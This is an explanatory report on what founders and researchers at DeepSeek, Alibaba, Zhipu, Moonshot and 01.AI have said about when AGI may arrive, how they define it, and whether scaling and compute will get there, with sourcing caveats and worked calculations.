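# What Chinese AI lab founders have said about the pace toward AGI

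## Who speaks for China's AI labs, and what do they mean by AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Several of China's leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Since 2023, their founders and senior researchers have discussed it in interviews, at conferences and, in one case, at a closed investor meeting whose transcript leaked. They have also said, with varying precision, when they expect AGI and what stands in the way.

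It helps to distinguish their goals ("We are building AGI") from their forecasts ("Within ten years") and from conditions that give no date ("Once models can keep learning on the job").

### The speakers

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and runs it as chief executive. He made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer model, and the fund financed the lab until 2026. DeepSeek's best-known models are the V series and R1, the cheap reasoning model that startled Silicon Valley in January 2025. Outside investors first joined in 2026, in a round of about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). According to Sinocism (2026), Liang himself put in 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and a state AI investment fund 1 billion, with smaller firms making up much of the rest. Liang's share was thus about 40% and the state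 fund's about 2%. A second round followed in the autumn. Gonzalez (2026), in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported that the company had twice raised its target, and Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, among the investors.

Two of the speakers come from Alibaba, which funds its AI work from its own business. Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) was chief executive of both the group and its cloud division when he gave the keynote that made him the most quoted Chinese executive on superintelligence. In it he also announced a budget of 380 billion yuan over three years for AI infrastructure. Lin Junyang was technical lead of Qwen, Alibaba's family of largely open models, until he resigned on 3 March 2026, according to TechNode's *Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba,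 sources say* (2026). Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) quotes his post announcing it the next day: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." He was still at Qwen when he made his January 2026 remarks, but they are no guide to Alibaba's present plans.

Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Zhang Peng is its chief executive. Yang Zhilin founded and heads Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. Zhipu is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, while Moonshot is privately funded. In June 2026, Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* put Zhipu's market value at $95 billion, Moonshot's valuation at $30 billion and DeepSeek's at about $59 billion.

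Unlike the others, Kai-Fu Lee speaks as an investor at least as much as a lab head. He runs Sinovation Ventures, an investment firm with $3 billion under management, and founded 01.AI, which made the Yi models but has since stopped training the largest models itself. Earlier, he founded Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and ran Google in China.

### What they mean by AGI

Wu defines AGI as "an intelligent system with human-like general cognitive abilities" in the English text of his speech in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). He says its goal is to free people from 80% of routine work. That figure is the closest he comes to a numerical threshold, but it describes what he wants AGI to do once it exists, not how to tell whether it exists. Beyond AGI, he places artificial superintelligence (ASI), which surpasses human cognition, improves itself, and arrives in the last of three stages.

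Lee described AGI as "AI doing 90% of tasks better than 90% of humans", Goldfisher reports in *Kai-Fu Lee Says 2026 Will Be the Year of AI Agents*. Lee was speaking by video with the journalist Steven Levy at the TED AI conference in San Francisco in late 2025. His definition leaves open which tasks and which humans count. Nine in ten people have never drafted a contract or debugged a database, so a system could beat 90% of humanity at a specialist task and still be worse than every professional. The bar is far higher if the comparison is with people who do the task for a living. It is also unclear whether work such as plumbing and nursing counts.

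Alvin Wang Graylin reported a looser definition from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He wrote that Chinese labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike machine, and treat it as one long-term goal among several. His account appears in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of visitors' observations published by the Asia Society, a US institution. Graylin doesn't attribute the phrase to a particular lab, so it is better read as his impression of many conversations than as any company's policy. He suspects that the difference in framing contributes to misunderstanding between Chinese practitioners and some participants in the American debate.

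Suppose two people forecast "AGI by 2030", one using Lee's definition and the other the one from Shanghai. In 2030 a company gives a new model 100 separate accounting jobs, each with complete written instructions, and the model does 92 of them better than nine in ten accountants. If those jobs are typical of work in general, the forecast using Lee's definition has come true. But the model starts afresh every morning. It does not know which customers always pay late, or that the finance director wants a phone call before any large transfer. The company keeps its accountant because somebody has to write all this down for the model each time. By the Shanghai definition, the forecast has failed, perhaps by many years. Wu's 80% is a third test, because it measures the hours of work that machines take over from people, and a mediocre but cheap system might take over a great many.

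Liang thinks about AGI in much the same way as the company in this example. In 2023 DeepSeek announced that it would pursue what *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) calls "real human-level artificial intelligence". In the leaked 2026 transcript, Liang says that everyone defines AGI differently, but that this need not stop DeepSeek from aiming at it. He then offers a working test. He says that today's AI already outperforms people when given a clear question and the full context, but that it cannot replace an employee because nobody can give it the full context. It is less clear whether his AGI needs a body. He puts robots at the very end of his roadmap, after AI that develops its own successors, but calls the whole roadmap "AGI".

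### How models improve

Most of what the founders disagree about concerns a few technical ideas. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in making a language model. The model reads a huge body of text and learns to predict what comes next, and its average error in doing so is the "loss". Training takes computing power, or compute, most of it from specialised chips. The scaling law is the observed regularity that loss falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. In its simplest form it reads:

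loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the compute, a is a constant that depends on the model's design and data, and b determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI's researchers measured b at about 0.05 in 2020. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a drop of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss through compute alone would take 2^20 times as much, or roughly a million times.

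The formula can therefore be read as encouraging or discouraging, because progress is steady as long as somebody keeps multiplying the compute, but each multiplication costs far more than the last. A lab that is short of chips has good reason to work on *a* instead, by finding designs that reach a lower loss with the compute it has. Loss measures only the error in predicting text, and the formula doesn't show how low it must be for a model to do an accountant's job.

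A model also uses computing power while it works on a problem, typically to write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. This is called test-time compute. When Alibaba presented Qwen3-Max-Thinking in September 2025, it reported full marks on the AIME 25 and HMMT mathematics competitions, but the model had extra test-time compute and could use tools.

Neither method gives a model what an employee picks up in the first weeks of a job. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, is an unsolved research problem. In Liang's example, a new employee takes about two months to learn the company and the work. After that, you can say "call Xiao Wang over" and the employee knows who Xiao Wang is. An AI has not had those two months, so you have to tell it who Xiao Wang is, what his position is, where to find him and what to bear in mind when approaching him.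 Wu described a future in which models have this ability and "every interaction will act as fine-tuning", meaning that the model adjusts its own internal numbers as it works.

Liang sees continual learning as a step toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors and they help to build theirs. In his view, a model that can learn continually would speed up research at DeepSeek, and the faster research would produce the next model. The two ideas are easily confused, and one investor at Liang's meeting treated them as the same thing. Liang also admitted that nobody, including his own team, has found a method of continual learning that really works. The exchange is in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), an English translation of selected questions and answers.

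### How the statements reach us

Almost none of this was said in English, and the setting differs from speaker to speaker. Liang seldom talks in public. According to a January 2025 Reuters report in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, he had given two interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, in 2023 and 2024. English readers know them through translations, and the one in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* keeps some Chinese phrases beside the English so that readers can check them.

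Wu's views come from a prepared keynote he gave on 24 September 2025 at Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou. The wording is deliberate, so it is good evidence of what Alibaba wanted people to hear. But Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu had a commercial interest in convincing the developers in the audience that the future needs vast amounts of it.

Tang, Yang and Lin all spoke at the AGI-Next summit at Tsinghua University on 10 January 2026. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) covered the summit, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) provides an English transcript of the panel, with translators' notes in brackets. People answer one another and guess aloud more on a panel than in a keynote, so an offhand probability can later be repeated as if it were a considered forecast.

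The richest source is also the least reliable. On 20 May 2026 Liang spent about four hours online with investors in DeepSeek's first funding round, and in July a PDF presented as the transcript began to spread on the Chinese internet. The financial site Gelonghui published a long Chinese text, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting"), with a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Another Chinese outlet published its own version on 23 July, which the newsletter Sinocism translated using the AI model Claude and then edited. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, published the same day by the business news service Yicai, reported on minutes of the meeting, also without confirmation from Liang or the company.

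Liang's reported reaction is some evidence that the words are his. Two days later, Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, wrote for Bloomberg that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and it had not verified the transcript either. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Liang was reportedly furious and also postponed the company's stock-market listing. The pause was short, and by 5 August the round had resumed, according to dealmakers cited in Yang (2026), in *报道称DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元* ("DeepSeek reported to restart fundraising at a pre-investment valuation of 500 billion yuan"). At that point DeepSeek planned to raise 50 billion yuan, and by October it had raised about twice that.

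The text looks like the raw output of speech-recognition software. At one point Liang seems to say that Nvidia chips have a "social cost" of ten months. He means that they earn back their cost in ten months, as he explains several times earlier, and the Chinese for "social" (*shehui*) sounds much like the word for "recover" (*shouhui*). "Continual learning" twice comes out as something like "learning to go and learn". The errors in numbers are worse. The models that DeepSeek hopes to train next have 150 billion, 156 billion or "255" active parameters (the part of a model in use for each piece of text), which is an implausible series. Sentences break off, and asterisks replace the name of at least one other company.

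The gist of the leaked transcript has better support than its wording. In June, weeks before the leak, Jiang and Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Liang had repeatedly told investors at an online meeting in May that he was committed to AGI. Their source recalled him saying that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would "enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else. In the transcript Liang makes the same argument at length, including that DeepSeek won't work on video generation because it does not make models more intelligent. Graylin came away from Shanghai with the impression that DeepSeek regards multimodality, the handling of images and sound as well as text, as a prerequisite for AGI. That fits less well with the transcript, where Liang calls it a component that DeepSeek will build, but not part of the main line. Jiang and Chen's report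 leaves little doubt about Liang's aim, but the leaked text is the only source for many of the figures and for the exact phrasing of his conditions.

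## When do they expect AGI to arrive?

Chinese lab heads are more willing to say that AGI will come than to say when. Liang Wenfeng gave a range of years in 2024, but when investors pressed him in 2026, he named a condition instead. In 2025, Eddie Wu called AGI inevitable and gave dates for his data centres. The table converts the main statements into calendar years.

| Speaker | Date of statement | What they said | Calendar years | Commercial interest |
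|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | July 2024 | "two, five, or ten years" | 2026, 2029 or 2034 | His own hedge fund paid for the lab |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | December 2024 | About seven years (second-hand) | About 2031 | Invests in AI start-ups and runs one |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | September 2025 | AGI "now appears inevitable" | None | Sells cloud computing |
| Deli Chen, DeepSeek | November 2025 | "10 to 20 year horizon for AGI" | 2035 to 2045 | DeepSeek employee |
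| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | May 2026 (leaked) | AGI must at least learn continually | None | Was raising 50 billion yuan |

### Liang Wenfeng: a range, then a condition

In May 2023 an interviewer asked Liang whether he would train a general model or one for a field such as finance. "We're going to do AGI," he replied, in the translation of Yu's interview. He gave no date, but explained why he was starting with language models. He suggested that people may think by putting words together, so that what feels like thought is "actually weaving language in your head." If so, a machine that masters language might also learn to think, and human-like AGI could grow out of language models. Liang presented this as a conjecture to test. He had been talking to venture capitalists, but said he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the work.

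In a July 2024 interview with the same publication, he said AGI "could be two, five, or ten years" away but would happen "in our lifetimes". He added that even his own company had no agreed roadmap. The range is too wide to be much of a forecast, and even the firmest part, "in our lifetimes", could mean the 2060s for a man born in the 1980s. His earliest date, July 2026, has already passed. Two months before it, he told investors that existing models were not AGI.

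The 2024 interview is more informative about method. According to ChinaTalk's translation, DeepSeek had bet on mathematics and code, on multimodality, and on natural language. Liang called mathematics and code natural testing grounds for AGI because, like the board game Go, they are closed systems in which a machine can check its own work. Because a program either passes or fails its tests, a model can make thousands of attempts, keep what works and improve without a person marking each answer.

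That bet succeeded, but it did not produce AGI. In the leaked 2026 transcript, Liang says that models have overtaken the best people at olympiad mathematics and programming, but that the technique responsible stopped short of general intelligence. The full Chinese text from Gelonghui shows that by then he had a roadmap, which he described as a staircase.

Language models are the first step toward AGI. The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The step for 2026 is agents, which carry out a task over many actions, such as running a program, reading the error message and trying again. Each step builds on the one before it and has a limit. Liang expects agents to reach their limit and still be unable to replace an employee.

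Continual learning comes next. He says a model that has it could do everything a person can, including the research needed to build its own successor. He calls this self-iteration. Robots that do housework and care for the elderly come last.

Liang's main argument for this order is that it would save effort. Each step would make the next one easier, and once models can improve themselves, they can do most of the work on robots too. Starting with robots would mean years of drudgery, and he wants a route that doesn't require his staff to work overtime.

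One exchange about the order is confusing in English, probably because of a transcription error. In the selection translated by Momentum Works, the firm behind The Low Down, an investor asks why continual learning should come before "general intelligence", and whether DeepSeek will build that as well, which is an odd question for a company that exists to build AGI. Liang replies that doing it by hand now would be "tiring and bitter" and would take a great deal of data and labour. Earlier in the meeting he describes robotics in almost the same terms, so both speakers probably said "embodied intelligence", meaning AI with a body. If so, Liang was explaining why robots can wait, and continual learning is a much larger part of his idea of AGI than it appears in the English.

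Another investor asked whether AGI would arrive without any critical point. Liang agreed, but said that progress would still be non-linear because AI can speed up AI research. The two claims are compatible. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to build its first model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by a tenth. The tenth model takes less than five months, and all ten take about six and a half years instead of ten, yet nobody could say which of them was the first AGI. Small differences in the speed-up also change the date a lot. If each model saves a fifth instead of a tenth, the ten models take about four and a half years.

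Investors asked Liang three times for a date. One asked when continual learning would see a breakthrough, and he said that the whole world was working on it. Another asked when it might be solved, and he said that nobody had a method that really worked. A third asked in the meeting's chat how long it would be until AGI. Momentum Works omits this question, but it is in the Chinese text. Liang answered that Chinese models could roughly match foreign ones in a year or two, perhaps even in 2026. He said this would still not be AGI, which would at least have to be able to learn continually.

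Liang was willing to give timelines for other problems. He expected China to have largely solved its shortage of high-quality training data within a year, and he doubted that chip production would still be holding the country back in five. But he doesn't think of continual learning as a project with a schedule. When an investor asked how many researchers he assigned to it, he said that it needed hardly any chips and nobody full-time, only many people thinking about it. DeepSeek calls this "having a lucky dip". Anyone can try, and Liang could not say what decides who succeeds.

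Liang was raising 50 billion yuan, which gave him a reason to make AGI sound close, and it is to his credit that he didn't. But he also gave no date, so he can't be faulted for missing one. He told the same investors that DeepSeek would certainly achieve AGI as long as its team stayed together, and that the share options from this funding round would help keep it together, so his certainty was also an argument for the round. ChinaTalk points to a less obvious interest, which is that a company that is behind has reason to hope the race is far from over.

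### Deli Chen's longer horizon

Liang's colleague Deli Chen, a DeepSeek researcher, had looked further ahead six months earlier, at the November 2025 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, near Hangzhou. He was on a panel with representatives of five other local technology companies. Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* calls him "Victor Chen".

Most of his dates concern jobs. He expected a "honeymoon phase" for the next three to five years (until 2028 to 2030), when AI couldn't do many jobs alone but would make people more productive. In five to ten years (2030 to 2035), it would begin to replace some workers. In ten to twenty years (2035 to 2045), it might replace most workers and disrupt the social order. He wanted technology companies to warn the public about which jobs would go first and, in the last period, to act as "guardians of humanity".

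Chen mentioned a timeframe for AGI itself only at the end, when he said that today's technical problems could be solved on "a 10 to 20 year horizon for AGI". He may have meant that AGI will arrive in that period, or only that it is a sensible timeframe for thinking about AGI. If he was predicting its arrival, his earliest date is 2035, a year after Liang's latest.

Both men think that current models lack continual learning. Chen said that a model cannot go on learning as people do because its internal numbers are fixed once training ends. He blamed this for its "jagged intelligence", brilliant at some hard tasks and oddly poor at easy ones. Chen thought that models need more contact with the real world, through images, sound and robot bodies, to learn continually, whereas Liang, DeepSeek's founder, puts robots last, after continual learning. If Chen is right, Liang is postponing something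 that continual learning requires, and his route to AGI will take longer than he hopes.

Chen's remarks seem to be one researcher's honest guess. He works for DeepSeek, and warnings about a technology can also advertise its power, but telling an audience that success means replacing "the vast majority of human jobs" seems unlikely to win customers. Nothing in his remarks suggests that DeepSeek had adopted his dates.

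### Eddie Wu: from "early stages" to "inevitable"

Wu gives a keynote every September at Alibaba Cloud's Apsara Conference in Hangzhou, so his views can be compared from year to year. In 2024 he said that "we remain in the early stages of the AGI transformation". He said true AGI would need models with broader knowledge and more complex, many-layered reasoning, and that staying competitive would cost billions or even tens of billions of dollars. Alibaba published the text in Alizila's *AliViews* (2024).

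A year later he said that AGI "now appears inevitable". He pointed to gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to investment in the industry, which had exceeded $400 billion worldwide in the past year and was expected to exceed $4 trillion over the next five years. He argued that this investment would inevitably speed up the development of stronger models.

The mathematical evidence is weaker evidence of progress than it sounds. In 2024 Wu had already compared the models' mathematics to that of Fields medallists, who have won the highest honour in the subject, whereas the Olympiad is a contest for school pupils. Judged by his own comparisons, the models had got worse, which suggests that the comparisons were meant to impress an audience rather than track progress toward AGI.

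Most of the 2025 speech looked past AGI to artificial superintelligence. afraw (2025), in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, called it the first time that a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea. In Geopolitechs' English text, Wu sets out three stages:

1. **Emergence of intelligence.** Models learn from what people have written, and pick up conversation and reasoning.
2. **Autonomous action.** Models use tools and carry out tasks for people. Wu placed the industry here in 2025, and called better coding a necessary step toward AGI.
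3. **Self-iteration.** Models learn directly from the physical world, rebuild their own training systems and surpass people.

Wu's argument for the third stage is that most of what AI knows about the physical world is second-hand, because people have already summarised it. Machines that learn only from these summaries will struggle to find patterns that humans have missed. He gives the example of a car company planning next year's model. Today an AI would see customer surveys, but if it had all the data from the vehicles themselves, it could design a better car than any number of meetings would produce.

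Wu's view is closer to Chen's than to Liang's. Wu thinks AI must connect to factories, cars and other equipment before it can surpass people, whereas Liang expects a model to improve itself first and move into the physical world afterwards. The difference affects timing, because software can improve in months, while connecting the world's industries to AI takes years of contracts and construction. It also matters for Alibaba's business, since a company that connects its machines to an AI needs somewhere to store and process the data.

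Wu sounded more cautious in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025, at the same conference as Chen. He described the second stage as a transition toward AGI, "and we believe we are now at its very beginning". He said superintelligence "remains far in the future". Zhang (2025), in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*, summarised the speech as calling AGI "a present reality", but the transcript printed under that summary doesn't support it. Wu also said that China could meet its government's target of a new stage of "smart" economic and social development by 2035, but that target is for the use of AI across the economy and isn't his date for AGI.

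In his September 2026 keynote, Wu said that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as humanity does and could one day do 1,000 times as much. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) put the claim in its headline. Going from 3% to 1,000 times means growing about 33,000-fold, or doubling 15 times. In 2025, Wu had said that the use of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was doubling every two to three months. At that pace, machines would reach the 1,000-fold mark between early 2029 and mid-2030; if the amount doubled once a year, they would reach it in 2041. Reaching that mark would not show that any machine thinking was as good as a person's, so a date for it would not be a date for AGI.

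Wu did name 2032 as the year by which he wants Alibaba Cloud to run more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide, according to Alibaba's announcement, carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). 叶 (2026) reported in *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* ("Apsara watch: Alibaba's full-stack AI push") that Goldman Sachs put current capacity at about 5 to 6 gigawatts. Meeting the target would roughly quadruple that capacity, which is only two of the 15 doublings. The rest would have to come from more efficient chips and models, or from other companies' data centres.

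At the same conference, Alibaba presented an early version of what Wu had placed in his third stage. Its model Qwen3.8-Max ran for more than a month without human involvement, designing experiments, preparing training data and diagnosing its own faults. Over 33 rounds, its score on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. 李 (2026) reports in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* ("For machine thinking 1,000 times that of humans, Alibaba plans three things") that Wu now calls recursive self-improvement the path to superintelligence.

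The experiment is evidence that a model can do part of the work of improving itself, but it is weaker evidence that Wu's third stage has begun. Alibaba credits the higher score to a combination of self-improvement and other training techniques, so it is unclear how much of the five-point gain came from the model itself. A month of automated training runs also doesn't give the model the direct contact with the physical world that Wu had said this stage requires.

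Wu has a clear commercial interest in calling AGI inevitable. In August 2026 he told investors that Alibaba could gain market share quickly only by building AI computing centres. By the end of June the company had spent 190 billion yuan, half of its three-year AI budget. If demand for AI computing stops growing, Alibaba will have overbuilt. This doesn't make Wu wrong about AGI, but he would have reason to call it inevitable whether or not he could see when it was coming.

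### Kai-Fu Lee, Zhipu and Moonshot

In December 2024, Lee reportedly said AGI was about seven years away, which would put it around 2031. He may have had a different standard in mind than his 90% definition of AGI, which he gave almost a year later.

His business was changing at the time. According to the introduction to an interview with him that Sun (2024) published that month, start-ups training large models now had to prove they could keep increasing their revenue. 01.AI was promising fast, cheap models and refusing to spend money on unprofitable users. A seven-year wait suits a company like that, because AGI would be close enough to keep investors interested in AI but far enough away to leave years for selling products based on today's models.

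There is much less to say about the timelines of Zhipu and Moonshot. Zhipu has public shareholders and Moonshot depends on private investors, so both have reason to present AGI as a goal worth funding. At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie called for a better business environment but told other founders not to wait for a perfect one, because it would never come. He said long-term persistence was what mattered, according to the summary in Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. This advice did not include a forecast of when AGI would arrive.

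Another speaker at the summit explained why forecasting is hard for labs that have mostly been catching up. In ChinaTalk's transcript, he says that once somebody has shown something can be done, as with pretraining, Chinese teams are confident they can work it out within months. But they don't know how to achieve long-term memory or continual learning, or even whether it can be done.

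## Do they think bigger models and more computing power will get there?

Zhipu founder Tang Jie and DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng both expect models to keep improving as labs make them bigger, but neither thinks size alone will produce AGI. They disagree about whether the improvement is worth paying for. Tang says each further increase in size improves the models too little. Liang says DeepSeek is still far from any limit because it has never had enough chips to reach one.

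### What is possible and what is worth the money

In January 2026, shortly after Zhipu's stock-market listing, Tang questioned the returns from scaling at the AGI-Next summit, which he had convened. In Geopolitechs' transcript of the panel, he accepts that scaling "still brings value", since a lab can get a better model by going from 10 terabytes of training data to 30 or 100. But he asks what the lab gets back for the $1 billion or $2 billion it spends, and says "the math doesn't work" if the improvement is tiny. He has the same objection to retraining the underlying model for each new version and then repeating its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the approaches that worked.

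He proposed judging labs by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of resource, and called brute-force scaling "the dumbest way" to raise the upper limit of intelligence. He did not say how to measure that gain. Two labs with much the same model could get different results, with one looking efficient because it measures exam scores and the other looking wasteful because it measures revenue.

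In his keynote the same day, though, Tang said "we'll probably keep scaling", in ChinaTalk's translation. He distinguished scaling the known, by adding more data, from "scaling the unknown", by looking for undiscovered methods. He seems to object only to labs that keep adding data and do little else.

Liang gave his view to investors four months later, in the meeting whose leaked transcript remains unconfirmed. In Momentum Works' translation, he said, "I currently see no ceiling to the scaling of language models," and he meant American models as well as Chinese ones. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026), a blog post that adds commentary from an imagined future, gives another English version. In it, Liang says that if Silicon Valley has hit a ceiling, that is a matter for Silicon Valley, and that Chinese labs have not scaled nearly as far. DeepSeek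 chooses the size of its models by working backwards from the chips it has, and Liang doesn't claim that the resulting models are big enough.

Both men can be right, because the cost of the next step depends on how much a lab already spends. If one lab spends $50 million on a training run and its rival spends $1 billion, ten times the compute would cost the first lab an extra $450 million and the second an extra $9 billion. If the scaling law holds for both, each lab's error would fall by the same percentage. By Tang's test, scaling is therefore a much better deal for a lab that is behind, and Zhipu is behind too.

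The smaller lab may still struggle to earn its $450 million back. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, told the panel about a well-paid engineer with ten tasks a day. The best model gets nine right and a weaker one gets five, and somebody has to fix the five failures. So companies will pay extra for the best model, and a lab could improve its own model a lot without winning those customers. That matters more to Tang, whose company has public shareholders, than to Liang, who told his investors that money was definitely not a problem.

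In practice, Liang and Tang disagree about how many chips to buy. Liang wants as many as he can get at a reasonable price, and said his purchasing department would have done brilliantly if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in a year. Tang would rather find a way to need fewer. But research on continual learning, which Liang considers necessary for AGI, needs hardly any chips. So even by his own account, more chips would give DeepSeek better models without necessarily bringing it to AGI.

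### Has Tang's new paradigm arrived?

Tang told the panel that he "truly" believed a paradigm shift was coming in 2026 and that Zhipu was working hard to lead it. He thought it might come from continual learning, memory or multimodality. He argued that new ideas tend to appear when labs invest heavily and stop seeing gains, and that universities were now better placed to find them than before. A couple of years earlier, many Tsinghua professors had no AI chips while companies had tens of thousands, but he now put industry's advantage at about tenfold.

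Continual learning was still unsolved when Liang met his investors in May. But Tang's prediction is hard to judge, because the speakers disagreed about what would count. Yao thought "self-learning", in which models improve from their own experience, was already happening gradually. His example was Cursor, a coding tool whose makers were retraining it on users' data every few hours. By that standard, the shift had begun before Tang predicted it.

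The clearest surprise of 2026 was that pretraining, the oldest part of the training recipe, began improving much faster at OpenAI. In November the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of 13 of those models by METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of writing. Still, the acceleration supports Liang's view that there was no ceiling in sight.

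### Getting more out of each chip

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, spent his talk at the summit on two ways to improve a model without simply making it bigger, according to ChinaTalk's summary.

One is token efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each token of training text. Moonshot adopted Muon, an optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. Yang said Muon doubled token efficiency, so a model could learn from 10 trillion tokens what had previously taken 20 trillion. This saves compute, and it would help even a lab with unlimited chips, because good text is scarce. Training became unstable, so the team added QK-Clip, which limits extreme values in the model's calculations. It then trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, without a breakdown.

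The other is long context, the ability to take a lot of text into account at once. Yang pointed out that Transformers, the design behind most language models, outperform an older design, the LSTM, because their prediction error is much lower on long passages. Agents need long context because every action and error message adds to the text, and K2 can use tools 200 to 300 times in a row. But a standard Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so ten times as much text means about a hundred times as many comparisons. Moonshot's next design, Kimi Linear, avoids most of these comparisons and runs six to ten times faster.

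Muon gives Moonshot no lasting advantage over a lab with more chips, because Moonshot has published its method and US labs can use it too. Yang also said that intelligence is unlike electricity, because tokens from different models are not interchangeable. If he is right, Tang's measure, "intelligence efficiency", has no common unit.

Lin Junyang, who then led Qwen's technical work at Alibaba, was less impressed by long context, which he said often makes models "dumber". He was more interested in test-time compute. OpenAI's "o" series suggested to him that a model could become smarter just by thinking for longer. OpenAI's figures support at least the larger point that progress doesn't require a better base model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure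 of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

However, thinking for longer still takes more computing power. A model that writes ten times as much before it answers needs roughly ten times the computing power to serve the same customers. Lin said Chinese labs already used most of their compute just to meet delivery commitments.

Kai-Fu Lee cut costs the most. In late 2024 he said that 01.AI had trained its Yi-Lightning model on 2,000 chips for about $3 million, and argued that start-ups should build models cheap and fast enough for ordinary businesses to use. In January 2025 he said that 01.AI would stop training the largest models, which he thought only big technology companies could afford, and the company set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba Cloud. Later that year it was selling businesses software built on DeepSeek's models. His retreat is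 evidence of what a start-up can afford, but offers little evidence about the limits of scaling, since Alibaba had the money and kept training large models.

### How large is the compute gap?

Lin told the summit that the US might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He was more worried that OpenAI and other US labs could put huge amounts of it into research on the next generation of models.

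The moderator asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin put the chance at 20% and added, "And I consider that optimistic." Yao thought it "highly likely", provided China overcame its shortage of advanced chips.

Lin did see one advantage in having few chips, because it forces labs to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware, which rich labs have little reason to do. He hoped that China might go on to design models and chips together, and regretted missing an earlier chance to do so. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him what models would look like in three years, because a chip takes about that long to produce. He didn't dare to commit to an answer, but it turned out to be Transformers, which he was already using.

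Liang has described the gap in two ways. In his July 2024 interview, translated by ChinaTalk, he said that China's best labs needed about twice as much compute as the world's best because their model designs and training methods were less efficient, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data, which made the gap fourfold. By May 2026 he was telling investors that Chinese labs had too few chips.

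Liang said that DeepSeek had reached its current level with a twentieth of America's compute. According to Zhang's report on the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Liang also estimated that the largest US models had about 800 billion active parameters, against tens of billions for the best Chinese ones. US labs rarely publish such figures, so his number for their models is a guess.

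He was much less consistent about how far behind this left DeepSeek. In a single answer in the transcript, he gives the lag as 12 months, 12 to 18 months and 6 to 12 months, then sums it up as "two years behind". The minutes that Zhang saw put it at 12 to 18 months. Liang wanted to cut it to between three and six months.

A rough check, which is the author's own and not Liang's, shows that a twentyfold gap in compute could produce a lag of about this length. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. As Epoch AI describes the method, researchers work out how much of the growth in capabilities came from extra training compute and how much from better software. A lab with a twentieth of the compute then has to wait until algorithms are 20 times as efficient:

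6^t = 20, so t = ln 20 / ln 6 ≈ 1.7 years

With Lin's range of 10 to 100 times, the wait is between 1.3 and 2.6 years.

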